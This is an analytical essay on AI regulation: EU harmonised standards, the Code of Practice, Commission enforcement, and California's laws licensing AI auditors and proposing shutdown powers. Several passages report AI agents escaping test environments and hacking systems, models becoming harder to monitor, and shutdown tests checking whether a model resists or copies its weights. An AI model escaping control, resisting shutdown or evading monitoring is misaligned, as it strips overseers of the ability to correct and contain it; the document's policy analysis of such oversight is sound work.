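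CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). The Commission announced the standard's citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that providers who apply the standard will be presumed to comply with Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality-management system. The presumption does not extend to the articles on accuracy, data or human oversight.

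The European Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, which many companies already used, and refused to accept it, although doing so could have saved time. In its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said that the standard and the Act differed fundamentally in what they meant by "risk" and in the purpose of their management systems. ISO generally treats risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm to people. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives a developer no presumption of conformity with the Act.

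The Commission's refusal is evidence that its review is more than a formality. In February 2025, about a dozen officials had also reviewed every draft and complained about how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. The checklist they used requires reproducible tests, which AI evaluators would find hard to provide, and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices.

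### The postponement and the fallback

The standards were so late that the EU changed the law. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start.

| High-risk system | Who checks it before sale | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics | The provider | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
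| Biometrics | The provider if it fully applies harmonised standards, otherwise a notified body | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Standards were missing, and Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) notes that several member states were also late in designating notified bodies and the authorities that will enforce the Act.

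The Commission had first proposed that the duties start once standards or other support were ready, or on the later dates if they were not ready by then. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to count on another extension. Fixed dates were the better choice because company employees help draft the standards, and under the first proposal a company that wanted more time could have gained it by slowing the committee down.

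The 16-month delay also gives companies more time to launch systems that may be exempt from the high-risk duties for years. A system on the market before the new date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities get less favourable treatment.

If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss a deadline or deliver an inadequate text, the Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, which also bring a presumption of conformity. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no plans to write them. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate.

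The Commission has good reasons to be cautious about writing detailed rules itself. It would need engineers for every subject, and industry would probably resent its rules more than rules that industry's own experts had helped to write. But guidance gives a company no presumption of conformity, and the fallback puts little pressure on a late committee because the Commission so plainly prefers not to use it.

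### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Models such as GPT and Claude come under a different part of the Act. Since August 2025, their developers have had to document them and adopt a copyright policy. Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the Commission had not asked for harmonised standards for any of these duties by October 2026.

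A Code of Practice fills the gap. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and about a thousand companies, researchers and campaign groups could comment. The experts published the final text in July 2025, a few months late. This was about two years after the Commission's first request to JTC 21, which has since produced one citable standard. The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

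A developer can use the Code to show that it meets its duties, but gains no presumption of conformity. One that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The list of signatories published in August 2025 included no leading Chinese developer.

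The safety chapter requires more outside testing than any earlier industry commitment. A signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test a model with systemic risk, unless the model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company looked early and found nobody suitable. After release, the company must also give some outside evaluators free access, and it promises not to sue them for testing in good faith. Evaluators' reports go to the Commission's AI Office with the company's own account of the model, and in that respect the Code is stronger than the White House Accord.

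The exceptions could weaken it considerably. Evaluators are so scarce that a company could often truthfully say no suitable one was available. The signatory also chooses its evaluators, as in the auditee-pays model.

Developers still have to work out what some of the Code means. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers one commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for risk. Under it, companies are to assign four tasks: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the work is adequate. The report offers a legal interpretation of the commitment and a checklist that an auditor could use.

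The Code's drafting raised familiar doubts about industry influence. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and another campaign group planned to complain to the Ombudsman about alleged conflicts of interest at consultancies the Commission had hired to support the work. The Code's authors are less independent if people with clients in the industry organise their meetings and summarise the comments.

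### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information, order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to give them access. Such an evaluation resembles the re-inspection in the Gujarat experiment. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office and national authorities.

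Days before the Commission's powers began, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their agents' hacking incidents before disclosing these publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In October the AI Office sent both companies formal requests for information on security, outside evaluation and monitoring, and in November it asked for more. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, writes that these questions covered the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

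Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. So far the Commission has announced no fine against either company and no evaluation of their models by its own experts.

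A legal dispute could slow these cases. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the agents escaped during tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Act does not apply during testing but begins to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Some lawyers disagree. The official's reading makes practical sense, since the victims suffer the same damage whether or not the model is on sale. But it would let the EU act only after an escape, too late to prevent it by inspecting the test environment.

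The Commission also depends heavily on what developers tell it. In an open letter to EU leaders, several non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell ask the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about, for example, computing power and evaluation results. According to Uuk's summary, their reason is that the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations.

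### Private authors of public rules

Harmonised standards are formally voluntary, but the Court of Justice ruled in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that they form part of EU law because of their legal effects. This makes it harder to defend keeping them behind a paywall. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toys. The Commission refused, citing copyright and the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest in access to the law justified disclosure.

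The Commission reads this ruling narrowly. It accepts that it must disclose standards cited in the Official Journal, which now include EN 18286, but argues that drafts, minutes and agendas have no legal effect and so remain confidential. This reading is plausible, but it gives citizens free access only when it is too late to influence the text. They can comment during the public consultation, but by then the committee has settled most of the structure.

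Secrecy matters more for AI standards than for toy standards because the AI committee must make choices that measurement can't settle. When the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September 2025, she wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights. An engineer can work out the right size for a choking test from the size of a child's throat, but no measurement can determine how much more often recruitment software may wrongly reject women than men. The Act doesn't give a figure either. The Commission can reject a standard that conflicts with the Act, but it says it otherwise has no power to interfere with the technical content.

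Nobody knows for certain who makes these choices. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) argues that large technology companies dominate JTC 21, and most of the members it counted came from companies and consultancies. In response, the Commission cited a questionnaire from the committee's own task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts.

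The two counts may be compatible. A self-employed consultant with corporate clients could be counted as "independent" in one and as a corporate representative in the other, and campaigners may have been more eager than company staff to answer a questionnaire about inclusiveness. The Commission cannot settle the matter because the committee's membership list shows only which national body appointed each expert. The committee's code of conduct also restricts what participants may reveal about one another's identity and employers.

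Public money gives civil society a better position in Brussels than at ISO. The EU funds four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers in standard-setting, though none of them can vote on the final text. Together they receive about €4.2 million a year on average, which has to cover every subject from toys to AI. Small Business Standards chairs the working group on risk and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group, while the environmental organisation mostly monitors the AI work.

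There are good reasons to let companies help draft the standards, but they don't explain why the public shouldn't know which companies take part. In defending the system, the Commission correctly argues that drafting needs people with technical knowledge and that companies will be the main users of the standards. The single market also benefits buyers as well as sellers. A public agency that tried to replace JTC 21 would need the same experts and would probably be no faster.

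Corporate Europe Observatory wants the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients and make the minutes public. The first two demands would impose little burden and would not slow the drafting. Full publication of working documents is harder to judge, since experts may compromise more easily in private and standards bodies earn part of their income from selling standards. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She cannot compel it to agree, but the Commission could make disclosure a condition of its next request to the standards bodies, including any request for standards on general-purpose models.

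## How American states and Congress would license AI auditors

A company that follows the EU's Code of Practice picks its own outside evaluators without needing an authority to approve them. California, by contrast, has passed two laws that deal with the auditors themselves, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors, and SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. Both are related to a more ambitious idea, in which licensed private firms would do much of the work of regulating AI.

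### Private regulators with a public licence

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out that idea in "Regulatory Markets" (2023). A government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses private regulators that can show their methods will achieve that outcome, and requires every company in the field to hire one. Each regulator writes its own detailed rules and builds its own monitoring tools. Companies can switch regulators, so a regulator that finds a cheaper way to reach the same outcome wins business. The government supervises the regulators and can withdraw a licence.

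Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would compete to invent better rules, unlike Europe's notified bodies, which check products against rules that other people wrote. That is attractive because nobody yet knows the best tests for AI. But a company that can choose its regulator may prefer the most lenient one, as banks did with credit-rating agencies. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking whether each regulator's clients meet the target.

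Such a check works for car accidents, which are frequent enough to count, but badly for catastrophes. Suppose a strict regulator's clients have a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and a lenient regulator's clients have a 2% chance. After ten years, the strict regulator has about a 90% chance of a clean record, and the lenient one about 82%. The government would probably see two clean records and renew both licences. It would have to judge the regulators by something more common, such as near misses or faults that a second team finds.

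Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI for the Trump administration, proposed a voluntary system in "A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence" (2025). A public body would license private certifiers, and developers they certified would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. The certifier would audit the developer every year and could withdraw the certificate. Reckless or deceitful developers would lose the protection, and the public body could revoke the licence of a certifier that ignored violations.

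Ball's plan is voluntary, but it gives developers a reason to join, which Responsible Care and the White House Accord did not. Victims would bear the cost, because they could still sue the person who misused the model, but that person might have no money. Protection from lawsuits is also worth most to a developer that expects its models to cause harm, so the scheme could attract careless companies unless the certifiers were strict. Developers would have an incentive to seek the easiest certificate that still kept them out of court.

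### How to pay a private regulator

Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han used evolutionary game theory to examine this danger in "Both Eyes Open" (2024). In their model, an AI company that skips precautions gets ahead in the race to develop AI but risks a disaster. A private regulator can invest in a thorough way of detecting unsafe behaviour or settle for a weak one. Companies tend to copy more successful companies, and regulators tend to copy more successful regulators, so profitable practices spread.

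The main result is that thorough regulators earn nothing if the government pays a bounty for each unsafe company caught. Companies learn to behave well under thorough regulators and to cut corners under weak ones, so the thorough regulators catch nobody. Bova and his co-authors recommend "vigilant incentives", under which every regulator receives a reward unless the government finds that it missed unsafe behaviour it should have detected.

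As an invented example, suppose a thorough audit costs $0.3 million more than a weak one, and the bounty is $1 million. Once companies have adapted, neither auditor earns a bounty, so the thorough one is $0.3 million worse off. Now suppose the government instead pays each auditor $1 million but withholds it for a missed fault, and a weak auditor has a 50% chance of being found out. The weak auditor can expect $0.5 million, while the thorough one keeps $0.7 million after the extra cost. The thorough audit is more profitable if the chance of discovery exceeds 30%.

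The government still has to re-inspect companies to find what an auditor missed. The incentive also weakens if every company behaves well, because a weak auditor then has nothing to miss. The model's payoffs are assumptions, and it can't be used to estimate how often real auditors would cut corners. But the policy it supports is consistent with the experiment in Gujarat, where auditors earned more when their readings matched the second inspection.

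### Two failed attempts to require audits

California's legislature has considered compulsory audits twice. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, according to LegiPlex. Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill's backers removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030, to meet opponents' concerns.

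SB 53's main duties apply to large frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. If an incident threatens imminent harm, they have 24 hours to tell the authorities. The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Incident reports and companies' assessments of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models are exempt from public-records requests, according to the bill text from the California Legislature.

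Each company writes the framework it must follow, so the law gives legal force to promises of very different strength. It also leaves the state to find out for itself whether a company has kept its promises. A developer that broke its own rules in private might face no consequences unless an employee spoke up or an incident exposed the breach.

### AB 1405 and the register of auditors

The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) applies to "covered" audits, which assess the controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs in order to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct one without registering with the Government Operations Agency. An auditor must list the California laws it audits against, its accreditations and the standards it applies, and explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The agency publishes these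 details. The law does not require the agency to test an auditor's competence before registration, so the register is a weaker check than accreditation.

The definition may leave out much of what AI evaluators do. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so an audit of whether it did would probably count. A test of how much a new model could help someone design a virus might not count, unless the developer needed it to comply with the framework or another state law. Developers may therefore describe commissioned work as research or evaluation to keep it outside the rules.

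The independence rules for covered audits are fairly strict. An auditor must refuse the work if it has a financial, business or employment tie that could reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. Faculty, whose owner helps Anthropic sell its products, might have trouble with this rule. An auditor also cannot audit a system it helped build, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit as an employee of the audited company in the previous 12 months.

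The rule on future jobs is weaker. An earlier draft barred an auditor from working for the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final text forbids individuals from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they could apply the day after signing. The law also states that reasonable payment for an audit is not in itself a forbidden interest, so audited companies can still pay their auditors.

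The auditor's report must describe the results, the evidence behind them, possible remedies for each fault and whether the company followed its internal safety protocols. It must also disclose the audit's limitations, including any important systems or information the auditor could not see. This is close to the honest certificate described earlier, but the law requires only that the auditor give the report to the company. No one has to publish it or send it to the state.

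The agency can obtain information when it investigates a complaint about an auditor. Auditors must keep their evidence for at least ten years and may not stop their employees from reporting violations. The law does not set up routine inspections of audits like those of the accounting oversight board, so a careless audit could go unexamined if nobody complains. If the agency finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register, after giving it a chance to correct the violation, and refer the case to the attorney general.

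Licensed accountants get special treatment. They meet the rules on reports and independence if they cover the required subjects and follow their profession's own standards, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them. This makes it easier for large accounting firms to enter a market that needs staff. These firms know how to document evidence and manage conflicts of interest, but few of their accountants could tell whether a model had a hidden dangerous capability.

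### SB 813 and the official experts

SB 813 began much closer to Ball's proposal. In the first version, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models and applications for renewable three-year periods. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

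Later drafts dropped that presumption and proposed a state commission to write standards for AI auditors. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the commission would have set minimum standards for obeying California law and advanced standards for systems that went well beyond it. IVOs would have judged whether systems met the advanced standards. The non-profit Fathom sponsored the bill. The final version removed the commission and its two sets of standards, and gave the work to the Government Operations Agency.

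The enacted law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to publish criteria for designating IVOs. At a minimum, the agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of AI systems, has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free of control by the company it assesses. Applicants must submit the tests and methods they propose to use. The agency must also set up working groups on standards that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and write procedures for suspending or ending a designation for reasons such as misleading audit reports or poor cybersecurity.

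An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The IVO may still fear that an unfavorable result will lose it the client. The law's requirement that an IVO have no "operational" dependence on the company could be harder to satisfy. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that when METR helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, the investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied free. The agency will have to decide how much such help an evaluator can accept before it becomes dependent.

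Every year, an IVO must send the agency and the legislature a summary of its methods, with any changes to its application and any changes in its governance or funding that affect its independence. The law does not require the IVO to include its findings, so lawmakers will not learn from this report whether any developer failed an assessment.

A developer gains little in court from an audit under SB 813. The fact that an auditor followed one of the identified standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm caused by AI. Mondaq (2026) suggests that courts may treat the audit as a mitigating factor. Courts could probably already do this under ordinary negligence law, and the clause doesn't specify which side the audit should help.

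Dropping the presumption protects victims from a lenient certificate, but it also removes the main reward Ball would have offered developers. Developers can hire an IVO, another auditor or nobody. An IVO that loses its designation can keep any client that doesn't care about the designation, so the threat of losing it is mild for now.

### Newsom's faster timetable

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which brought some of the deadlines forward.

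| Step | Deadline in the laws | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the application rules and criteria for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Open the register of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban covered audits by unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 | No change |

Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 for the register, but the order gives only the December date. Registration will therefore be optional for about 13 months if the agency keeps to the timetable. All the new deadlines fall after Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor could relax them with another order, though the dates in the laws would still apply.

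The order also required the agency to recommend changes to the state's AI laws by 16 November. Possible changes included placing IVOs inside large developers, having IVOs verify the developers' safety frameworks, requiring a way to shut down frontier models, and making companies report more of the incidents in which they lose control of a model.

### The November report

The agency responded with an 85-page plan, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The agency consulted the state's emergency services office and four outside experts, including Hadfield, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The plan keeps the private regulators proposed in her 2023 paper but gives the state a much larger role.

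The state would set binding minimum standards for safety, security and transparency. Licensed IVOs would turn these into test procedures and assess large developers throughout training and deployment, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The IVOs would give regulators their unredacted findings. This would close the largest gap in AB 1405, under which only the company receives the audit. Regulators could also compare findings from several IVOs and notice one that never reported a serious fault.

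Developers would have to show that they complied with the standards. If they couldn't, a court could make proof of compliance a condition of further development, according to Rob Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a podcast episode in favour of the plan. This burden of proof suits the field because auditors often find no fault but can't show that none exists. It also makes the standards difficult to write, because no developer could prove that a model is safe in all circumstances.

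A compulsory licence would give the state much more power over auditors than the present designation does. An auditor with ten clients like the one in the earlier example, each worth $1 million a year for five years, would lose $50 million if it lost its licence. If a false pass still had only a 5% chance of discovery, the expected penalty would be $2.5 million. That would only equal the cost of an honest report, so the state would still need to catch more false passes or change who hires the auditor.

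The November report suggests the second remedy. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says the state should consider having officials assign auditors, much as the Federation of American Scientists proposed for a federal clearinghouse. Assignment would greatly weaken the competition that Hadfield and Clark wanted, because an auditor that gets its clients from an official has less reason to invent a better test. The state could restore some of that incentive by rechecking a sample of audits and giving more work to the auditors that missed the least, an approach similar to Bova's vigilant incentives.

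A surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors would help fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. This is an odd source of money, since it would raise the price of audits without paying anyone to check them. Other recommendations would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and would cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

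### Emergency powers

Officials could order a shutdown if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. The order would take effect at once, although the developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. The emergency services office would then investigate. According to CalMatters, the power is meant for cases in which a company refuses to contain the system.

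Every large developer would also need a tested shutdown plan, and an independent evaluator would check it. Wiblin says the tests would have to cover whether the model might resist, copy its weights elsewhere or leave the controls open to outsiders. An auditor can observe such a test directly, which makes this one of the easier safety claims to verify. Passing would not guarantee that the company could shut down copies that had already escaped.

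The state would also gain a reserve power to limit how much computing a company devotes to automated AI research, in which models help to build their successors. Companies would report their computing use every quarter. AI Special Session's campaign page *Newsom* quotes the November report as saying, "We do not recommend that the state impose a cap immediately." The campaign wants a cap now, because officials may recognise the danger too late. But a cap needs a definition of AI research that companies cannot evade by renaming the work, and nobody has yet tested one in law.

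### Turning the advice into law

All this is advice that the legislature would have to enact. Saxena reports in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that in late November Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days. The legislative calendar made that unlikely. Unfinished bills from the previous legislature lapsed on 30 November. The legislative expert Chris Micheli explained in KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026) that the new legislature was due to meet on 7 December for about two hours of organising business, then recess until 4 January.

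Newsom announced on 1 December that he would issue another executive order the following week to prepare agencies for laws he expected to pass within a few months. He said four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). He didn't name the lawmakers, but Senator Josh Becker has proposed a bill on the pace of AI development, and Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, has proposed safety standards and mandatory evaluations.

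The decision now rests mainly with the legislature and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra. He has promised to move quickly on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. Wiblin points out that Becerra's list omits the cap on automated research. The list also leaves out who would assign the auditors. Companies could quietly remove that detail from a bill and still claim to support independent verification.

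A California law passed in an ordinary session in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. Lawmakers could make it effective immediately by passing it as an urgency measure, which requires a two-thirds vote in both houses. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in each house, but a few doubtful members could demand weaker rules in return for their votes. In a special session, lawmakers could pass the law by a simple majority, but the state constitution would then delay it until the 91st day after the session ends. CalMatters describes the special-session route as immediate, which would be true only if the law passed as an urgency measure.

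### Objections to licensing auditors now

The California Chamber of Commerce strongly opposed AB 1405 while it was still a bill. Its representative, Laura Bennett, told a committee that it was "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging the quality of AI auditors, according to Citizen Portal. She warned that a register without such standards would encourage questionable audits and create distrust. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition replied that businesses could not work without audited financial statements, and that registered auditors could bring similar confidence to AI.

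Bennett's premise is largely correct. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and a company could easily present a registration number as a sign of quality. The agency's website has to say that registration is not an endorsement, but customers may never visit it. But her objection is a better argument for adding standards than for having no register. A public list of who audits AI companies, which methods they use and any complaints against them would be useful even while the methods were immature.

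Compulsory audits could also make some audits less thorough, because a company that now invites a demanding evaluator to look for unknown dangers might instead buy the cheapest audit that satisfied the law. Plants in Gujarat did something similar when they paid auditors less than a proper audit cost. The risk is especially large if auditors have to check only whether a company followed its own framework, because the company can make the audit easier by promising less. Binding state standards would prevent that, and the abandoned draft with two levels of standards would have given careful companies some credit for doing more.

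The most practical difficulty is the shortage of evaluators. METR has six people working inside Anthropic, and Apollo planned to place six at OpenAI. If each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord had four teams of that size, covering different risks, the teams would need 144 specialists. That is a large share of the few hundred people in the field, and it doesn't count anyone needed to re-inspect audits. Even Wiblin, who wants California to act within months, says there are not enough qualified evaluators to examine every company in depth.

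If California waits for more evaluators before requiring audits, they might not appear, because few people will start an audit firm without customers. Setting a fixed future date for the requirement would let firms hire and train in advance. California could begin with the largest developers and the dangers that evaluators already know how to test for, then expand the requirement each year. Officials would also need time to hire their own experts and money in the next state budget to pay them.

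### Illinois and other states

Illinois's SB 315 would require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, a year before California's ban on unregistered auditors begins. The two approaches could support each other. California's agency could publish criteria for a good auditor in 2027, and the Illinois requirement would give the designated firms customers.

State licensing schemes could also conflict. MLex (2026) expects other states to follow California, and each could create its own register, independence rules and form of report. Developers release the same model across the country, so several audits of the same controls would waste the time of scarce specialists. To limit this duplication, SB 813 directs the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards and to accept work done for substantially similar requirements, as far as practicable.

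States solved the same problem for boilers with a shared engineering code and nationally commissioned inspectors. Accountants hold state licences but take a uniform national examination. States could license AI auditors in a similar way without waiting for Congress, if a few large ones agreed on the qualifications and accepted one another's audits. However, AI does not yet have agreed tests comparable to the boiler code, and states might standardise auditors' paperwork long before it does.

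### What Congress might do

Congress could replace these state schemes with one national system. The VET AI Act, a bipartisan Senate bill first introduced in 2024, would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for checking AI systems and study what qualifications outside assessors should have. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would instead make developers of advanced models take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Companies that deployed a model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The VET AI Act would build up the private auditing profession slowly, while the Risk Evaluation Act would give the government the central role and would need far more public experts.

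MLex reported in September that federal legislation was stalled, even though Newsom and the major AI companies were asking Congress for national standards. They may want different laws. A federal minimum would let California keep stricter rules, while a federal ceiling would override them. Companies that sell nationally have good reason to prefer a ceiling, and a low ceiling would leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

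Congress can override state AI laws but has been reluctant to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a long moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to draft legislation overriding many of them. A president's order alone cannot repeal a state law. Wiblin, citing what he hears in Washington, says an override is practically ruled out in the current session and would struggle in the next Congress because so many voters distrust AI. He advocates the state plan, but the Senate vote and the long stalemate support his view. An override looks unlikely in the next few months, but it could become more likely later as part of a bargain that also gave the public some federal protection.

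The courts may be a more immediate threat. Wiblin expects companies to argue that California is regulating beyond its borders, denying them due process or violating their freedom of speech. The Supreme Court weakened the first argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it rejected a challenge to California's rules on pork even though most of the farms were in other states. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it held that due process allowed officials to halt dangerous mining before a hearing if the company could get a prompt review. The proposed shutdown power is similar, so it has a reasonable chance of surviving if the law defines the emergency narrowly.

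The speech argument could affect the audits themselves. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated content such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges thought the law probably forced the companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. California would find it easier to defend a law requiring AI companies to give auditors test results and access to a model than one requiring them to publish their views on whether AI might cause a catastrophe.
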